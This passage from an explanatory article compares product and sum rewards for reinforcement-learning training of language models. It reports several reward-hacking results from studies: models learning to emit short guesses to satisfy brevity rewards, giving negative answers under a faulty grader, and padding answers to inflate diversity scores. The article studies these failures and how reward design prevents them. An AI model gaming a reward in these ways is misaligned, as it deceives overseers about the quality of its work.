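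The harmonic mean matters here because a model can do well on valid proofs by accepting nearly everything. Judged on verdicts alone, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Its arithmetic mean is slightly higher than GPT-5.2's (67.2 vs. 66.0), but its harmonic mean is much lower (54.4 vs. 65.9).

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, with a reward that rates the verdict and the explanation together. They run it eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs do, which amounts to multiplying eight gates. This catches errors that most runs miss, but it also rejects more valid proofs. If each run independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, the eight together would reject 34%.

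### Does multiplying beat averaging?

In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide the comparison missing from the DeepSeek work. They trained a model to answer questions about images after first deciding whether each question needs step-by-step reasoning. They scored that decision, the quality of the reasoning and the final answer, and the main part of the reward was the product of the three scores.

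| Combination | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

(The columns are benchmarks for mathematical, logical and general questions about images.) Shu and colleagues explain that with the average, the model could make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer.

Other comparisons found smaller differences or none. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) trained a smart-home assistant with a product reward, and replacing the product with a sum lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%. *Self-Harmony* (2025) trained a model on maths and reached similar performance with a product and a weighted sum, though the product led to slightly faster improvement at first. *Self-Harmony* set the sum's weights to match each component's influence in the product, which may be why the results were close.

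### Paying for an honest failure

DeepSeek's reward for the model that writes proofs is only partly a product. This model writes a proof and then grades its own work, and its reward is

format × (0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The self-assessment score is the accuracy of the model's grade for its own proof multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the accompanying critique. The table compares this reward with a plain product of the two scores, assuming the right format and a full rating for every accurate critique.

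| Proof | What the model reports | DeepSeek's reward | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 | 0 |

With a plain product, a model that could not solve a problem would gain nothing by admitting it. The sum rewards honesty when the proof fails, while the product inside it still prevents the model from earning those points with a false critique. The weights also give a correct proof a higher reward than an honest failure.

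The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It generated and checked many proofs for each problem, so the result reflects much more than the reward formula.

### Rewarding good answers that differ

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, because the algorithm keeps strengthening whatever already scores well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried to prevent this with a method called DARLING. Its reward is

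quality × diversity

The quality score comes from a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, or, for maths problems, from checking the answer. For diversity, a classifier identifies which answers to a prompt mean essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model writes eight jokes about programming. Six are versions of the same good joke, one is a new joke and one is gibberish. Each version of the repeated joke differs from two of the other seven answers, so its diversity is 2/7, or 0.29.

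| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated good joke | 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| New good joke | 0.7 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Both rules put the new joke first, but the sum also ranks gibberish slightly above the repeated joke.

Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary user requests. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores are the share of comparisons the model won, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows the average number of different answers the model gave to the same prompt.

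| Reward | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only, modified GRPO | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Including diversity clearly worked, since the model kept the variety it had before training. Multiplying instead of adding made much less difference. The product was 2 points better on AlpacaEval, while the difference on ArenaHard was well within the margin of error. Li and colleagues put both scores on the same scale before adding them, and they chose to multiply partly because a product doesn't need this step.

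The third row shows that part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from a separate change to GRPO. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which can magnify meaningless differences between answers with nearly equal scores. DARLING omits this division. That change alone raised the AlpacaEval result by 3.8 points and accounts for most of the improvement on ArenaHard.

On competition maths, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers from 23.4% to 26.9%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, as one would expect if its attempts varied more.

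The measure of diversity mattered more than how it entered the formula. Li and colleagues also tried measuring diversity by counting the four-word sequences in an answer that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. In maths, the model often raised this count by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its accuracy fell to 22.5%, lower than with training on quality alone. Multiplying by correctness did not prevent this padding, because a padded answer can still be correct.

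### Adding logarithms as a logical AND

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) made an earlier argument for multiplying rewards. They worked with reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Such a model gives each answer a score r, and the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), turns the difference d between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the first.

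Wang and colleagues counted an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The probability of that is σ(r − reference), and their combined reward for two qualities is

log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂)

Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If people's judgments of the two qualities are independent for any given answer, that product is the probability that the answer is good on both, so the sum acts like a logical AND. The reward models' scores cannot show whether the judgments are independent, because each model predicts judgments of only one quality.

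Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Adding the raw differences gives 4.39 for both answers. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the balanced answer wins.

In their experiments, training with the new reward produced more answers that beat the original model's typical answer on both qualities, compared with training on the best weighted sum of raw rewards. The new reward also did better after light training, when models had little opportunity to game it, which suggests that the AND effect was real.

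Later work was less favourable to the logarithm. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it on a single reward with a small model, Gemma 2. The reward kept rising during training while the quality of the answers fell. After training, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 47.6% of comparisons, adjusted for length. The figure was 0.1% with the raw reward and 70.8% with the sigmoid alone.

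The logarithm therefore prevented a collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues recommend bounded rewards. The sigmoid is bounded between 0 and 1, but its logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Their test involved only one quality, so it does not contradict the AND result, but it suggests that multiplying the probabilities directly might be safer than adding their logarithms.

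The reference answer also fixes a problem with DARLING's formula. People's choices determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the model equally accurate but change the ranking by quality × diversity. If a quality score is negative, more diversity lowers the reward. Subtracting the reference answer's score cancels any constant added to every score, and applying the sigmoid then gives a score from 0 to 1 with a definite meaning.

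### Google's advice to add

AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and revise programs, and builds on the highest-scoring versions. Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve warns that multiplicative objectives can become "hyper-sensitive to minor variations in the denominator", and suggests subtracting weighted costs from a weighted benefit instead.

The warning mentions a denominator, so it is mainly about ratios, such as accuracy divided by running time. If a timing error makes a 2-millisecond program appear to take 1 millisecond, its ratio doubles. If the score instead subtracts 0.01 per millisecond, the same error changes it by only 0.01. A search that keeps the best-scoring programs will tend to keep those whose running times were measured as too short, so the advice is sound for denominators that can be close to zero.

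When scores between 0 and 1 are multiplied, an error in a low score changes the product by a large percentage. Coarser scores can reduce this problem. When Shu and colleagues had the judge model give yes-or-no verdicts instead of ratings on a continuous scale, their results improved by 2.1 to 4.4 points. They think judges cannot reliably tell a 0.7 from a 0.8.

Sums can also be sensitive to scale. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO tends to ignore rewards that vary little between answers when it trains on several rewards added together. In one case, a translation model improved its readability score while neglecting consistency with the original. The AlphaEvolve guide tells users to rescale scores before adding them.

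### When most products are zero

A more general objection is that products can leave an algorithm with nothing to learn from. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that the prompt then contributes nothing to training.

Suppose a reward multiplies three pass/fail gates and a model passes each one 30% of the time, independently. Only 2.7% of its answers pass all three, so in about 80% of groups of eight answers, every answer scores zero. If the reward added the gates instead, all eight scores would be equal in only about one group in 600.

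The problem fades as the model improves. When answers pass each gate 80% of the time, 51% pass all three, and fewer than 1% of groups have eight equal scores. A 51% success rate is close to ideal, since *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that the signal from a reward of 0 or 1 is strongest at 50%.

However, when no answer in a group is correct, the extra signal from a sum of accuracy, format and length rewards the shortest and neatest wrong answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared sums with products in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. The length score has a fixed influence on a sum, but its influence on a product is proportional to the task reward, so length makes no difference among answers that are all wrong. Adding the length score lowered the task reward at every weight they tried, but the task reward kept rising when they multiplied by the length score instead.

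The length factor never reaches zero, so a long correct answer still earns more than a wrong one. An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward. A stronger length factor made answers much shorter but limited how much their quality improved. A different reward that combined correctness and brevity led a model to guess.

A product therefore suits a model that already succeeds sometimes, especially if one component is much easier to raise than the others. Developers can help a model reach that stage. Shu and colleagues first trained theirs on 400,000 worked examples, then removed trivial or unsolvable tasks before starting reinforcement learning.

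If success is too rare even then, the search needs credit for partial progress, and a sum can provide it without allowing a bad trade. For a program that plays games, the AlphaEvolve guide suggests

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

with w below 1. The second term can then never be worth as much as one match. It helps the search tell a narrow defeat from a heavy one, but no number of points can make up for a lost match.

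## Training on correct and short answers: a joint reward that led to guessing

Language models that solve maths problems step by step often write far more than they need to, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore sometimes reward short answers as well as correct ones. Multiplying the two rewards ensures that a short wrong answer earns nothing, but a long correct answer then earns nothing either. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a model trained this way can learn to guess.

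Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on hard maths problems. The correctness reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The brevity reward was 1 for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes one at a time. Answers could not exceed 512 tokens. One tested rule for combining the rewards takes the minimum of the two. For rewards of 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, so this rule is a product of two gates.

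The table shows results on 1,498 problems not used in training. "Correct" is the share of single attempts that were right, and pass@4 is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts. The last rule listed for each model is Li and colleagues' repair, explained below.

| Model | Reward | Correct | pass@4 | Average length | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Before training | 0.068 | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 |
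| 1.7B | Correctness only | 0.310 | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 |
| 1.7B | Average | 0.119 | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 |
| 1.7B | Product | 0.125 | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 |
| 1.7B | Correctness gate, brevity bonus | 0.282 | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 |
| 4B | Before training | 0.049 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| 4B | Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| 4B | Average | 0.207 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 4B | Product | 0.205 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
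| 4B | Correctness gate, brevity bonus | 0.438 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

With both the average and the product, answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough to state a number. In one problem, the task was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. The small model trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The one trained on the average wrote only that the answer was 1. Under the product, both responses would have earned zero, the first because it was slightly too long and the second because it was wrong.

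### Why the average favours guessing

Li and colleagues proved that combining rules lead to this result if they treat the two rewards alike and give more for one success than for none, as the average does.

The proof uses a simplified model that chooses among three behaviours. The first earns neither reward. The second, guessing, is always short and is correct with probability η. The third, reasoning, is both correct and short with the same probability η. When it is not both, it is correct but long with probability ρ, and otherwise earns neither reward.

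Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so reasoning gives the right answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%. The expected rewards under the average are

guessing: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

reasoning: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505

Guessing earns more reward on average because it is always short, while reasoning is not always correct. In general, guessing leads by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the extra reward for one success over none, which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. The theorem shows that GRPO, the training algorithm described in the previous section, then ends up always guessing, even if the model reasons most of the time at first. This result applies to an idealised GRPO that follows the average update without random variation.

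The theorem doesn't cover the product because an answer that is only correct or only short earns the same as one that is neither. In the simplified model, guessing and reasoning both earn 0.1 under the product. The proof's treatment of ties implies that whichever starts out more common would take over, so the theory doesn't predict that a product will always lead to guessing.

The theorem applies to adding log-sigmoids, which Wang and colleagues proposed as a logical AND, when the rewards are 0 or 1. Each logarithm can then take only two values, so the total depends only on how many of the two rewards are 1. After GRPO's rescaling, this is the same as training on the average. Li and colleagues still tested it, and the models learned to guess, with 12.5% and 20.0% of answers correct.

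### Why the product led to guessing too

We can use the results for the smaller model to calculate what each behaviour earns under the two rules.

| Behaviour | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (trained on correctness only) | 0.212 | 0.043 |
| Guessing (trained on the product) | 0.563 | 0.125 |
| Shorter reasoning (trained with the repair) | 0.416 | 0.164 |

Under the average, guessing earns more than either long or shorter reasoning, so the reward itself is at fault. Under the product, guessing earns almost three times as much as long reasoning, but shorter reasoning earns the most. The larger model's results have the same order, with 0.118 for long reasoning, 0.205 for guessing and 0.332 for shorter reasoning.

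Training on the product therefore did not maximize the product. Li and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their figures if the test problems resemble the training problems. The gaps of 0.039 and 0.127 exceed their reported noise of about 0.02.

The models' starting point probably explains much of this. Before training, they usually wrote nearly up to the 512-token cap, and only 0.6% of the smaller model's answers and 0.3% of the larger model's were both correct and short. If the smaller model's successes had been spread evenly over the problems, only about 5% of groups of eight answers would have earned any reward. A guess that is right one time in eight succeeds about 20 times as often as the smaller model did at first, and guessing is easier to learn than fitting a sound solution into 200 tokens.

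Once a model starts guessing, it is unlikely to return to reasoning. The smaller model's pass@4 was 0.142, barely above its 0.125 for single attempts. Four independent guesses with a 12.5% chance each would have included a correct answer on 41% of problems, so the model must have given nearly the same guess every time. If all eight answers in a group are the same guess, they earn the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO. The model could learn shorter reasoning only if it happened to write out a solution, which it had almost stopped doing.

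Models can stop reasoning even when brevity isn't rewarded. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained to label texts. Its reasoning began to shrink towards nothing after about 70 training steps, once guessing the label earned at least as much reward as reasoning first.

### Where the same reward worked

The product did not lead to guessing in every test. Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a 128-token limit and problems chosen to suit those models. With the product, both learned to reason within the limit, and 55% to 62% of their answers were correct. Training on correctness alone reached 76.6%, so rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy. The Llama models solved about half of their problems before training, which probably gave them many more short, correct answers to learn from.

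A looser limit helps too. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, kept falling as the answers got shorter. At the start, all 16 of the model's attempts earned 0 on nearly half of the problems.

They kept the reward and changed the training algorithm in three ways:

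- They rescaled rewards by their spread over the whole batch instead of within each group, because cutting off long answers made the group figures erratic.
- They let unlikely words gain probability faster. Many of these were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", with which a model begins a new line of reasoning.
- They skipped problems on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward.

With all three changes, answers became 69% shorter on average, and accuracy rose slightly on all five benchmarks. Without the third change, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, which Liu and colleagues call a "suboptimal local minimum". This supports the view that the search can fail even when the reward's maximum is good. Li and colleagues' runs already included a version of the second change, so it is not enough to prevent guessing.

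Another approach is to tighten the limit gradually. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward and compared a fixed limit of 2,000 tokens with one lowered from 4,000 to 3,000 and then to 2,000.

| Model | Accuracy before | 2,000 from the start | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 56.8 | 56.9 (4,650 tokens) | 57.4 (3,574 tokens) |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 65.7 | 61.7 (3,429 tokens) | 63.2 (3,370 tokens) |
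| QwQ, 32B | 85.6 | 82.7 (4,824 tokens) | 82.4 (4,494 tokens) |

The limit applied only during training, so answers could exceed it in the tests. The gradual schedule gave better accuracy and shorter answers for both small models, but did not help the large model keep its accuracy. Hou and colleagues warn that a limit far below a model's usual answer length can seriously damage performance. Li and colleagues' 200-token limit was less than half their models' usual answer length, and the 512-token cap had already cut off many answers.

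### A reward for negative answers

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the brevity reward with a reward for giving a negative number as the final answer. The new reward imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

| Reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | Negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
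| Average | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × negative | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Product | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Correctness gate, bonus for negative | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The product failed for a different reason here. On 95% of the problems, the correct answer is not negative, so no answer can earn any reward. A model can therefore answer every problem with a negative number without losing any reward, and could reach the maximum if it solved the other 5%. A better search would have found good behaviour with the brevity reward, but with negative answers, even a perfect search would earn no more reward by solving most of the problems.

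The smaller model kept most of its ability, apparently because what it learned from the few problems where it earned a reward carried over to the rest. The larger model did not, and neither did the Llama models. Their pass@4 fell to 0.083 and 0.235, compared with more than 0.92 when they trained on correctness alone.

### Correctness as a gate, brevity as a bonus

Li and colleagues' repair makes correctness a gate and adds a bonus for brevity. With R_P for correctness and R_A for brevity, the reward is

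R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, as in their main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1.

This is still a product, but its second factor never falls below 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 2/3, it is the formula Zhao and colleagues used to stop an image editor from returning its input unchanged, except that correctness replaces execution and brevity replaces consistency.

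For the smaller model, the expected rewards are now 0.125 for guessing, 0.177 for long reasoning and 0.223 for shorter reasoning. The model can therefore raise its reward by first learning to solve problems and then shortening its solutions. A wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so GRPO never makes it more likely. Li and colleagues proved that in their simplified model of training, the language model ends up reasoning for any λ above zero, provided that reasoning sometimes produces a correct answer that is not short.

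Compared with training on correctness alone, answers were 33% shorter for the smaller model and 44% shorter for the larger one. Pass@4 fell by 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points respectively, and the larger model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. About 39% of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate gave these answers no reward, so the model seems to have learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve and then done the same on others.

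The gate also worked for programming, where the second reward was for fast code. On the larger model, averaging the two rewards lowered pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, because the model wrote fast programs that were wrong. The gate kept pass@4 at 0.595, and the programs ran about 11% faster than those from training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues did not test the product on programming.

### Why the size of the bonus hardly matters

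As λ grows, the reward for a long correct answer approaches zero and the formula approaches the plain product. But when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, and the model never went back to guessing.

GRPO's rescaling explains this. At λ = 4, a long correct answer gets a reward of 0.2. In a group of four where the other answers are all wrong, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, which give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The long correct answer loses credit only when a short correct one appears in the same group. With the plain product, its reward is 0 and it never gets credit, so even a tiny reward makes a large difference.

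The same rescaling makes small weights unreliable when rewards are added. If brevity has a weight of 0.1 and no answer in the group is correct, a short wrong answer still gets full credit. In a version of the simplified model where no answer can earn both rewards, guessing can win even with a weight of 0.001 if reasoning succeeds no more than 20% of the time. In the experiment with negative answers, almost all of the smaller model's answers ended up negative at every weight Li and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed this.

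### Earlier and later tests of the gate

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had already used such a gate. On top of the correctness reward, it gave an extra reward to correct answers that stayed within 4,000 tokens. The total, R_P + R_P × R_A, is twice Li and colleagues' reward with λ = 1.

With GRPO, this gate raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy on four other benchmarks stayed the same or fell by about one point. The gate worked better with GDPO, an algorithm that rescales each reward separately before adding them. AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of AIME answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model had not started guessing even without the gate, so the gate had less to fix than in Li and colleagues' experiments.

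A gate that gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers may not always prevent collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested one, and in one run the reasoning still collapsed midway through training. Adding a penalty for long wrong answers made collapse much more likely, and every setting with this penalty collapsed, including one where it was a thirtieth of the bonus. The penalty makes a short wrong answer score higher than a long one, which restores the incentive that the gate removes.

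### Choosing which reward comes first

The gate requires one reward to have priority over the other. In maths, correctness clearly comes first, because a short wrong answer is useless. In style transfer, a sentence fails if either its style or its meaning is wrong, so both goals matter. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several main goals to future work.

When the priority is unclear, they propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and measuring how far its answers move from what the original model would have written. The reward that moves the model least becomes the gate. They expect a reward with an easy trick to push the model into strange behaviour, such as always giving the same negative number. In their eight comparisons, the second reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test chose correctness every time.

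The test requires an extra training run for each reward, and it measures how unusual a behaviour is, not whether it is useful. If a model already gave short answers, training it for brevity would hardly change it, and developers who relied on the test might use brevity as the gate. Developers who know that correctness matters most can skip the test.

### Shifting weight towards the reward that lags

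Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, kept the weighted sum but adjusted its weights during training. Their method gives each reward a priority by multiplying three signals. The first is high if the reward's average is below that of the others, the second if the reward varies a lot, and the third if it has stopped improving. The weights are proportional to these priorities and average 1.

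Suppose the average scores are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.95 for both format and length. Weights computed from the first signal alone are about 2.39, 0.31 and 0.31. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.61 instead of 2, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.39 instead of 1.

The table shows average scores on three maths benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO.

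| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, with twice as much for accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With adaptive weights, accuracy rose instead of falling sharply, but the model did considerably worse on format and length. Yuan and colleagues attribute this decline to hard problems, where the model often reached the 3,000-token cap before finishing.

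Their overall score, the arithmetic mean of the three columns, is higher with equal fixed weights (75.4) than with adaptive ones (66.8). Multiplying the averages would keep that order, with geometric means of 69.3 and 66.6. Multiplying the scores for each answer would probably reverse it, because a neat wrong answer would then score zero, and an unfinished answer is usually wrong anyway.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO, and 54.3 under PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO, much smaller gains than under GRPO.

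Yuan and colleagues compared their method only with other weighted sums, so it is unclear whether the method would beat a gate. Adaptive weights don't require anyone to choose a priority, but they give more weight to whichever reward is lagging. If a model were accurate but wordy, the weights would shift towards brevity.
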